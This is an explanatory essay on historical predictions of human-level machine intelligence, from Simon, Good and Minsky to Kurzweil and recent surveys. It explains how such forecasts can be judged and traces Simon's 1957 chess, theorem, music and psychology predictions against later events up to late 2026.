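# Historical predictions of human-level machine intelligence and how they fared

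## What was forecast and how a forecast can be judged

Since the 1950s scientists, engineers and writers have tried to predict when machines will be as intelligent as people. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist who had turned to computers, told operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Simon and Allen Newell published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build a machine far cleverer than any person. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has held since 1999 that machines will reach the human level by 2029, about three years from now.

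Any judgment of these forecasts has to start with what each one predicted, by when, and how confidently. Simon predicted a specific feat by a deadline, then made a much bigger claim without one. Good predicted machine intelligence well above the human level, but said only that it was more likely than not. Kurzweil may turn out right or wrong depending on which of his own definitions is applied.

### Why intelligence looked programmable

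The first stored-program computers ran in Britain in 1948 and 1949. They kept their instructions in the same memory as their data, so an operator could change the task by loading a new program instead of rewiring the machine. The same machine could work out a payroll, play draughts or, conceivably, hold a conversation. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell which is which.

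Early in 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer seminar of about ten people. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's Robert Morison was unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. The written request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), gave the field its name. McCarthy signed it with Marvin Minsky, a young Harvard mathematician who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. The four proposed that ten men meet for two months in the summer of 1956.

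McCarthy and his co-signatories conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also relied on the fact that if any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer imitate that machine. If both are true, creating machine intelligence is a matter of writing the right program. They allowed that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for the brain's higher functions, but held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the greater problem was that people lacked the skill to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

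The argument depends almost entirely on the conjecture. People recognise faces and follow jokes without being able to say how, and a computer can't be programmed to carry out steps that nobody can write down. The argument also provides no basis for estimating a date, since nobody knows how long it takes to find a missing idea.

The proposal covers seven topics: computers, language, nerve nets, the amount of calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. The four men admitted that they had made little progress on several of these. For instance, they suspected that much of thought consists of manipulating words by rules, but conceded that nobody had formulated the idea precisely or worked out examples. They also saw that a machine could solve some problems by trying every possible answer in order, but that this was inefficient.

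Heuristic programs offered a way around that inefficiency by searching with rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote the first of these programs. One of the programs proved mathematical theorems. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drew on histories of the period to identify two more reasons for researchers' confidence. Some of the first researchers believed that anyone who understood how to play great chess would also understand thinking, and most of the first researchers expected to find out within years how people think.

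The Dartmouth proposal gives no year for a machine with human abilities. Its one forecast is that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the problems in a summer. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) nevertheless treat it as one of five famous predictions about AI in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. One lesson they draw from the five is that experts are generally overconfident. At a 2006 conference, McCarthy said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought", according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes.

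### What counts as human-level

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a later name for much the same idea. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used the phrase in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years later, as Kahn recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). Simon and Good made their forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s, before the term was in use, so anyone who judges them against a modern definition of AGI has to interpret their wording in modern terms.

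Superhuman intelligence is a higher target, since a machine could match a typical adult at everything and still fall far short of it. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The usual word now is "superintelligence". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes a common definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

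Even small changes in a question's wording can affect the forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates. If machines reach both targets in 2080, the forecast for tasks will have been 33 years too early and the forecast for occupations 36 years too late.

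By the end of 2026 people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had argued in 2023 that it had, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser (2026) sets out their case in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a much higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, test them with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people, and count only a score of 100 as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories, which would limit a model that was perfect at everything else to 90. Someone who had forecast AGI for 2025 was therefore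 right by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard but, on these scores, wrong by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the Hendrycks definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when someone prompts it would qualify.

Companies have defined AGI in economic terms. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Kahn also cites press reports that a 2023 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a technology able to generate $100 billion in profits. By that definition, whether AGI has arrived depends on prices and customers as well as on what the machine can do.

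After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Ethan Mollick gave a definition in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. By that fairly narrow standard, he judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there. In November Elon Musk went further and announced superintelligence, after an Anthropic mathematician said that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the company's Claude model. The dispute that followed was as much about the meaning of the word as about what the machine could do. The AI researcher Yann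 LeCun replied, in remarks quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that machines still could not drive a car under all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours.

A single forecaster can also use more than one definition. In an email that Marcus (2024) printed in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a podcast network's account of an interview with him, AGI must do what experts in every field can do, all at once. Both sources give the date as 2029, and a machine could easily meet the first definition that year without meeting the second. The fair approach is to judge a forecast by the definition the forecaster gave when making it and, if there were several, to state which one is being used.

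### Five requirements and five verdicts

A forecast needs a target that an outsider can check. The best-specified target in this field comes from a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass Turing's test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must at least equal that of two of the three volunteers. However, a machine might pass this test and still be unable to do much of the work that people do.

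It also needs a date. Simon's "visible future" can never expire, so his largest claim can never fail.

Judging a forecast also requires knowing how confident the forecaster was. Grace and colleagues' respondents, taken together, gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027. If that year ends without such machines, the forecast will look fine, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance. One common scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, one of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 10% scores 0.01. Simon attached no probability to his chess forecast, so it is hard to say how much a miss would count against him.

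The conditions attached to a forecast also affect how it can be judged. Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", according to the text reproduced in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020). Grace and colleagues told respondents who answered about tasks to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A narrow condition such as Simon's does no harm, but a loose one can be used to excuse a miss, because the forecaster can nearly always find some disruption to point to.

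Anyone judging a forecast also needs the original source. Muehlhauser often found differences between what forecasters wrote and what later writers reported. Kurzweil wrote his email because Gary Marcus, a critic, had misread an interview and reported that Kurzweil had moved his 2029 date later. Publication dates can mislead too. References date Good's article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, to either 1965 or 1966, but he finished the first draft in April 1963, according to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

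With these five things in hand, a judge can reach one of five verdicts:

- Met on time: the target came about, as the forecaster defined it, by the stated date.
- Met late: the target came about after the stated date.
- Failed: the date has passed, and by December 2026 the target had still not come about.
- Open: the date has not passed, and the target has not come about.
- Too vague to judge: the wording lacks a date or a test of success, so that fair-minded readers could reach opposite verdicts from the same facts.

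A forecast that fails by its deadline can still be met late. If a forecast depends on a condition that does not hold, it lapses and counts as neither right nor wrong. The Dartmouth group's forecast of a "significant advance" by the end of the summer is too vague to judge because nobody had defined what would count as significant.

In an invented example, an engineer says in a 1985 lecture that, if computers keep getting cheaper at the current rate, there is an 80% chance that by 2005 a machine will do any clerk's job in an insurance office as well as the average clerk. The forecast has a target, a date, a confidence level and a condition, and the printed lecture is its source. It was met on time if a machine first manages the work in 2003, and met late if that happens in 2011. It has failed if no machine can do the work by December 2026. If she had named 2040, the forecast would still be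 open, and if she had said "before very long", it would be too vague to judge. If computers stopped getting cheaper in 1990, her condition was not met, so the forecast would not count as wrong.

How much a miss counts against her depends on the odds she gave. If she gave a forecast a four in five chance, one miss is ordinary bad luck. But if she made ten such forecasts and five failed, when she should have expected about two to fail, she was probably overconfident. Suppose a newspaper had reported the lecture under the headline "Machines will think by 2005". A reader who knew only the headline would judge her wrong even if the machine had been doing the clerks' work in 2003.

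The table lists the main forecasts in the order they were made. For those from 1957 to 1972, it uses the wording that Muehlhauser quotes, and where a forecaster gave a number of years, it adds that number to the year of the forecast. An "intelligence explosion" is Good's name for the rapid rise in ability that would follow if machines designed better machines. The "singularity" is the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the course of history unpredictable. Kurzweil's 2005 book put it in 2045, as his interviewer recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*. "Even odds" means a 50% chance. Donald Michie was a British AI researcher, Vernor Vinge a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and Hans Moravec a roboticist.

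| Who | Year made | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | A computer that an average judge fails to identify at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions | About 2000 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion, and three other feats | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) |
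| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines capable of any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1961 | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, "more probable than not" |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
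| I. J. Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |
| Marvin Minsky, as *Life* magazine quoted him (he denied it) | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| 67 computer scientists, in Michie's survey | 1972 | Computers with intelligence at the adult human level | By 2022, according to 59% of them |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
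| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers with the processing power of a human brain | The 2020s |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2029 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047, at even odds |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116, at even odds |

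## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion was one of four he made in his Pittsburgh talk of 14 November 1957, each with a ten-year limit. Simon delivered the talk, which he had written with Allen Newell. Their evidence was a handful of programs, mainly their own Logic Theorist, which had been running for little more than a year.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

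In September 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory describe a program that learned to recognise letters, and decided at once to study human thought by simulating it. Simon recalled in *Allen Newell* (1997) that he, Newell and Cliff Shaw planned to start with chess, switched to geometry and then settled on logic. They worked through their logic program by hand in December 1955 and had it running on a computer by the summer of 1956.

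The program tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The problems were about as hard as those in school geometry. A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a consequence of earlier statements. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which to take, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all.

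Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, explained how the program narrowed the search. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, trying four methods in turn:

- Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its variables.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B", then try to prove A.
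- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "a implies b", then try to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find a known theorem "b implies c", then try to prove "a implies b".

Suppose the target is "p implies p". Substitution fails because no known theorem is similar enough. Detachment requires proving p by itself, which is hopeless, since p could be any statement, true or false. Forward chaining then finds the known theorem "p implies (p or p)". That leaves "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

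The program also had a rule of thumb for choosing which theorems to try. It described each theorem by features such as the number of different variables, and attempted substitution only in those whose description matched the target's. This ruled out about 90% of theorems.

Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them. About half of the proofs took less than a minute on a machine that did about 15,000 operations a second, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program's proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's, according to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. Russell wrote to Simon that he was "delighted". The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected an article on the proof because the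 program was listed as a co-author.

The same experiments also suggested that the method might not scale. The time needed rose sharply with each extra step in a proof. Giving the program more theorems to draw on sometimes slowed it down. It spent about 45 minutes on theorem 2.48 when it could use all the earlier theorems, but only about 15 when it had just the axioms and one relevant theorem, because it explored fewer dead ends. According to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, the program managed a few simple theorems, but its main weakness was that its searches soon became far too slow.

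Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive method would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist, using rules of thumb borrowed from people, proved in minutes. But the estimate applied only to that method. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had programmed a different systematic procedure on a faster computer, and it proved all of *Principia Mathematica*'s 200 or so theorems of this kind in under three minutes of computing. The rules of thumb turned out to be unnecessary for these problems.

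### From logic to ill-structured problems

Simon's audience worked in operations research, which uses mathematics to improve decisions such as how to schedule a factory. He told them that their methods handled only well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve with a known, workable technique. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. His examples in the text that Conversable Economist reproduces include drafting a sick-leave policy, where the executive is looking for words, and judging the quality of an educational system, where the goal is vague.

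He thought heuristic programs would work on these problems too, because people solve them with the same kind of thinking they use in logic. Newell and colleagues expected the program a person uses for mathematical problems to resemble, in many ways, the one he uses to choose a chess move. They pointed out that the Logic Theorist broke problems into sub-problems much as the chess players studied by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did. If a few general processes underlie all problem-solving, a program that captures them in one field should need only new facts to work in another.

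Simon also cited a program that distinguished the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He warned his audience that such examples were "still very few".

A few months before the talk, Simon and Newell had taken a step towards a general method. They extracted a procedure they called means-ends analysis from the record of one person solving logic problems aloud. The procedure compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and applies an action that usually reduces differences of that kind. It became the basis of their General Problem Solver, which worked in several fields. But someone first had to supply a representation of the problem, and usually the available actions and the differences that each one reduced. Supplying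 these is easy for a logic problem, but it is most of the work of setting a sick-leave policy, because the problem is ill-structured until someone has done it.

The talk contains no calculation behind the figure of ten years. Simon cited only the existing programs and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". In three years he and his colleagues had gone from an idea to a working theorem-prover and the design of a more general program, and he apparently expected that pace to continue. On that basis he predicted that within ten years:

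1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would write most of their theories as programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

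*Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) reproduces the fourth prediction in full, though some later versions shorten it. The deadline for all four was November 1967.

### Chess: met 30 years late

Hans Berliner, a strong player who later wrote chess programs, laughed when he read the prediction. In a recollection reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he said that Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had never played a tournament game and showed serious weaknesses even in casual games. In 1958, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues reported the first program to play full games of chess. The best program at the deadline was Mac Hack Six, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could beat most casual players but was far weaker than the world champion.

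In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish champion, bet John McCarthy and other AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. This was a much easier target than Simon's, since Levy was well below world-championship level. The researchers still lost the bet in 1978, when Levy beat the leading program, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s and first beat grandmasters in 1988. In December 1989 the program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, although Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had beaten it easily.

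IBM's Deep Blue defeated Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. As Sullivan noted a few months later, no major chess organisation recognised it as a world title match. That matters little, since Simon had allowed for rules that kept computers out, and Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player. The prediction came true almost 30 years after its deadline.

The chess prediction came true by a method unlike the Logic Theorist's. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both sides, which makes roughly 30^80, or 10^118, possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program looks a limited number of turns ahead, scores each resulting position on things like material and king safety, and assumes that each side will choose its best move. Programs that imitated people examined only a few promising moves at each turn. This saved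 time, but a program that discarded the best move at the start could not recover it.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning made it practical to consider every move. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and the next move it examines allows a reply that captures the program's queen. It can drop the second move without examining the other replies. The final choice is always the same as in a full search. With 30 possible moves per turn, a full search eight turns ahead must score 30^8 positions, about 656 billion. Alpha-beta reduces this to about 1.6 million if the program examines the moves in the best order. Newell and Simon were among several people who developed the idea independently.

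Faster computers could then look further ahead. In 1980 the program Belle won the world computer championship, and its success suggested that a deeper search more than made up for a lack of chess knowledge, which many AI researchers had been reluctant to believe. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, had originally discarded moves after a quick assessment, but its developers gave this up because the time saved was often not worth the risk. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second.

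Imitating people proved harder because nobody knew exactly what to imitate. Berliner recalled that a master can look at a position for two seconds and then reconstruct it almost perfectly, and that the few errors tend to preserve each piece's role. Players cannot put this kind of perception into rules. Berliner thought there was no real hope of a program that played in the human style before neural networks, which learn from examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero supports his view. In 2017 it taught itself chess by playing against itself, then beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions. Selective search did eventually work, but with judgment the program had learned instead of rules written by programmers.

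### Why a chess champion was not a general intelligence

Newell explained in 1955 that he had chosen chess to learn what kinds of computers and programs could handle "ultracomplicated problems". He planned to do this by developing a program that learned to play well. Chess has a few exact rules, a clear winner and human opponents of varying skill to measure progress against. It also has far too many possible games to enumerate. People who play it well plan, weigh alternatives and learn from their mistakes, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would have to do the same.

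The step from chess to general intelligence assumed that a machine could play great chess only the way people do, using processes that people also apply to business or science. Deep Blue showed that there was another way, and its strengths were specific to the game. The program always had complete information about the position, could list every legal move, and could work out exactly what each move would do. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy can do none of this. McCarthy observed that the ideas that work for chess are inadequate even for Go, another board game, which has many more possible positions. Success at chess therefore gave little support to Simon's larger claim that machines would handle the whole range of human problems.

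### The theorem: what counts as discovery

The second prediction can be read in two ways. Colton, who judged it as of 2002, required the computer both to come up with an important theorem and to prove it. Under a looser reading, the computer only has to find the first proof of something people had already conjectured. No program came close to meeting either standard by 1967.

The four-colour theorem is the best-known early candidate. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share one. People had been trying to prove it since the nineteenth century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to about 1,500 cases and had a computer check them, which took some 1,200 hours. But they came up with the idea of the proof themselves and used the computer for the part that was too long to do by hand.

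The Robbins conjecture is a better candidate. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple conditions are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic, and the question stayed open for some 60 years. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found the proof after searching for about eight days. It built on earlier work by Steve Winker, who, partly with the aid of other programs, had found two simpler conditions, either of which would be enough to prove the conjecture. EQP proved that one of them held.

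Colton found other programs that met different parts of the standard. Graffiti proposed conjectures about networks that led to more than 60 papers, but it could not prove them. Otter found and proved new ways of reducing the axioms of group theory to a single one, but mathematicians did not regard these results as important. He concluded that no computer had yet discovered and proved a theorem they considered important. He thought the prediction had failed mainly because it assumed the computer would work on its own, and researchers had put much more effort into proving statements than into finding ones worth proving.

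The case for the looser reading became much stronger in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a smooth flow can break down so that its speed grows without limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, software that checks every logical step. OpenAI's staff had chosen the problem after hearing rumours of a rival result. A mathematician quoted in Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (2026) compared the achievement with Deep Blue's victory.

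On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he admitted he did not yet fully understand. The work relied on people more than OpenAI's effort did, but far less than the four-colour proof.

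A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Hindustan Times wrote in the days after the announcement that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported doing so. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a joint certificate, dated 21 November, that covers both the statement and the proof. It came from the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two bodies that support Lean and its library of mathematics. This account is more specific, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also reports the certification.

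| Result | Did a machine discover the statement? | Did a machine find the proof? | Checked by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | No | Only the checking of cases | Yes; another team later found a simpler proof, also by computer |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | No | Yes, after people had simplified the problem | Yes; mathematicians rewrote the proof in readable form |
| A way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Yes, though people set the goal | Yes | Yes; direct calculation confirms it |
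| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI, September 2026 | No | Yes | Mathematicians believed it correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No | Largely, with a person choosing the approach | Yes, by Lean specialists |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November 2026 | No | AI helped | No |

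The prediction had not come true by its deadline on any reading. On the looser reading, it came true 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture is important enough, and nearly 59 years late if only a problem like Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis is. None of these results clearly meets Colton's standard, because people posed all the famous problems, and the AlphaEvolve result, in which the machine found the number 48 itself, is much less important.

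### Music and psychology

Simon could already claim some progress on music when he spoke. He told his audience that a competent judge had found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting". Whether it had "considerable aesthetic value" depends on which critics count and how many must agree, which the prediction does not specify. In 1997, Sullivan could not think of any music that matched the prediction and asked the other members of his mailing list for an example.

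David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which composed in the style of dead composers, is probably the best candidate from those years. In a test at the University of Oregon in 1997, the audience took one of its pieces for genuine Bach. The music was convincing, but the listeners were not a panel of critics, and the program had learned its style from Bach's own works. The prediction is too vague to judge, since a generous reader could call it met late and a strict one could say that critics have never agreed.

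The psychology prediction is easier to grade at its deadline because historians have looked at what psychologists were doing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, read the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place for the new approach to catch on. They found few papers or symposia on computer simulation. As late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thought, though it owned a computer. In 1965–66 the computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that most of the younger psychologists he and Newell tried to recruit at his own university "did not become believers".

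Newell was still dissatisfied in 1972, five years after the deadline. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, a commentary on some of the best experimental work of the day, he wrote that half of him was "half distressed and half confused". He complained that psychologists kept testing one either-or question after another when they should have been building complete models of how people carry out a task. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

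The prediction therefore failed in 1967. Whether it has come true since depends on how loosely one reads its second half, which also counts theories that are qualitative statements about programs. Few would claim that most psychological theories are now programs, but a theory that merely describes memory as storage and retrieval might pass as such a statement, and by that standard a large part of modern psychology would count.

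### Simon's defence

In September 1998 William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In his reply (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon gave the reference and added, unprompted, that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that if placed in the equivalent position today, he would make them again "for the same reasons", and added, "Some people never seem to learn."

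Sixteen months after Deep Blue's victory, Simon had a point about the direction of progress. Computers had mastered chess and solved an open problem in mathematics, and psychologists routinely described thinking as computation. Many people in 1957 would have thought all of this impossible. But he had put "within ten years" into each of the four predictions, and the three that can be judged all missed. He gave no probabilities. If he thought each had an 80% chance, and the three were independent, the chance that all would miss was 1 in 125. But all three relied on research continuing at the pace of the mid-1950s, so they were not really independent and are better seen as one large mistake about speed than as three separate mistakes.

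Simon's claim that he would rely on "the same reasons" is harder to defend. He had expected success from programs that searched selectively, as people do, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching more. He complained to Colton that theorem-provers had also largely abandoned heuristic methods, in favour of complete ones that are guaranteed to find a proof eventually. A predicted result that comes late and through a different method does little to support the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI proofs of 2026 look a little more like what he had in mind, since a model proposes many arguments and a checker rejects the bad ones. But the models learned how to propose arguments by training on enormous amounts of data, which was not part of his case.

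In later years, Simon told Berliner that such predictions were also good for science because they "galvanized the field toward certain important goals". That is a sensible reason to set a target, but it doesn't support the ten-year date, which the 1957 talk presented as an estimate based on evidence. The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the talk in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, but he saw the attraction of this kind of forecasting. He gave "Never make negative predictions" as the rule for anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet.

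People knew enough at the time to make more careful predictions. Fortune (1958) wrote that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem, which is almost exactly Simon's second prediction without the date. Simon knew that he had only a few working programs, and his own experiments had shown how quickly proving slowed down as proofs grew longer. Anyone who had planned chess research around his ten-year estimate would have been wrong by three decades.

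## The 1960s forecasts of general machine intelligence, checked at the source

In 1957 Simon set deadlines for chess, a theorem, music and psychology, and in 1960 he set one for a machine that could handle the whole range of human problems. Minsky and McCarthy, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, are also credited with famous forecasts. People who think AI researchers always promise too much still quote them. Muehlhauser traced many of these quotations to their sources. Some are as bold as their reputation suggests, but at least one may have been made up.

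### Simon's twenty years

Simon (1960) wrote in *The New Science of Management Decision* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which means by 1980. He reprinted the passage in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), and the reprint has caused some confusion about the date. AGIRecord, an online list of AI predictions, dates the sentence to 1965 and its deadline to 1985. AGIRecord and *This week in The History of AI* both leave out the sentences before and after it.

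In those sentences, Simon was predicting what jobs people would have in 1980, based on the economic principle of comparative advantage. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems, and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level machine intelligence.

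But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better. Simon gave an example in another 1960 paper, which Langlois discusses in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Suppose computers do arithmetic 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only 100 times faster than stenographers. A firm with limited computer time should use it on the accounts and leave the dictation to people, because each hour of computer time replaces ten times as many hours of human work on the accounts. Simon expected such a firm to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

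The passage therefore doesn't weaken the claim. Simon wrote that "technologically" machines would be able to do any work, but that "economically" people would still do some of it. In the other paper he said that the ability to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", and he predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organisation. He made the same distinction in a 1966 letter to *The New York Review of Books*, where he argued that economic institutions, not technology, set the level of employment. Later summaries can blur it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which cites the 1965 book, assigns people the tasks "which can only be done by people", but Simon's forecast implies that no such tasks would remain.

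He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, by about 1970, but thought that replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" was much further off. This is consistent with the 1980 deadline, which left another ten years for sight and movement.

The forecast failed. No machine of 1980 came close, and in late 2026 LeCun still complained that machines could not drive a car under all conditions. The earlier date for the brain also passed without success. Langlois wrote in 2002 that computers might or might not have duplicated human cognitive skills since then, depending on what counts as duplicating them. The case that they have is much stronger now than it was in 2002.

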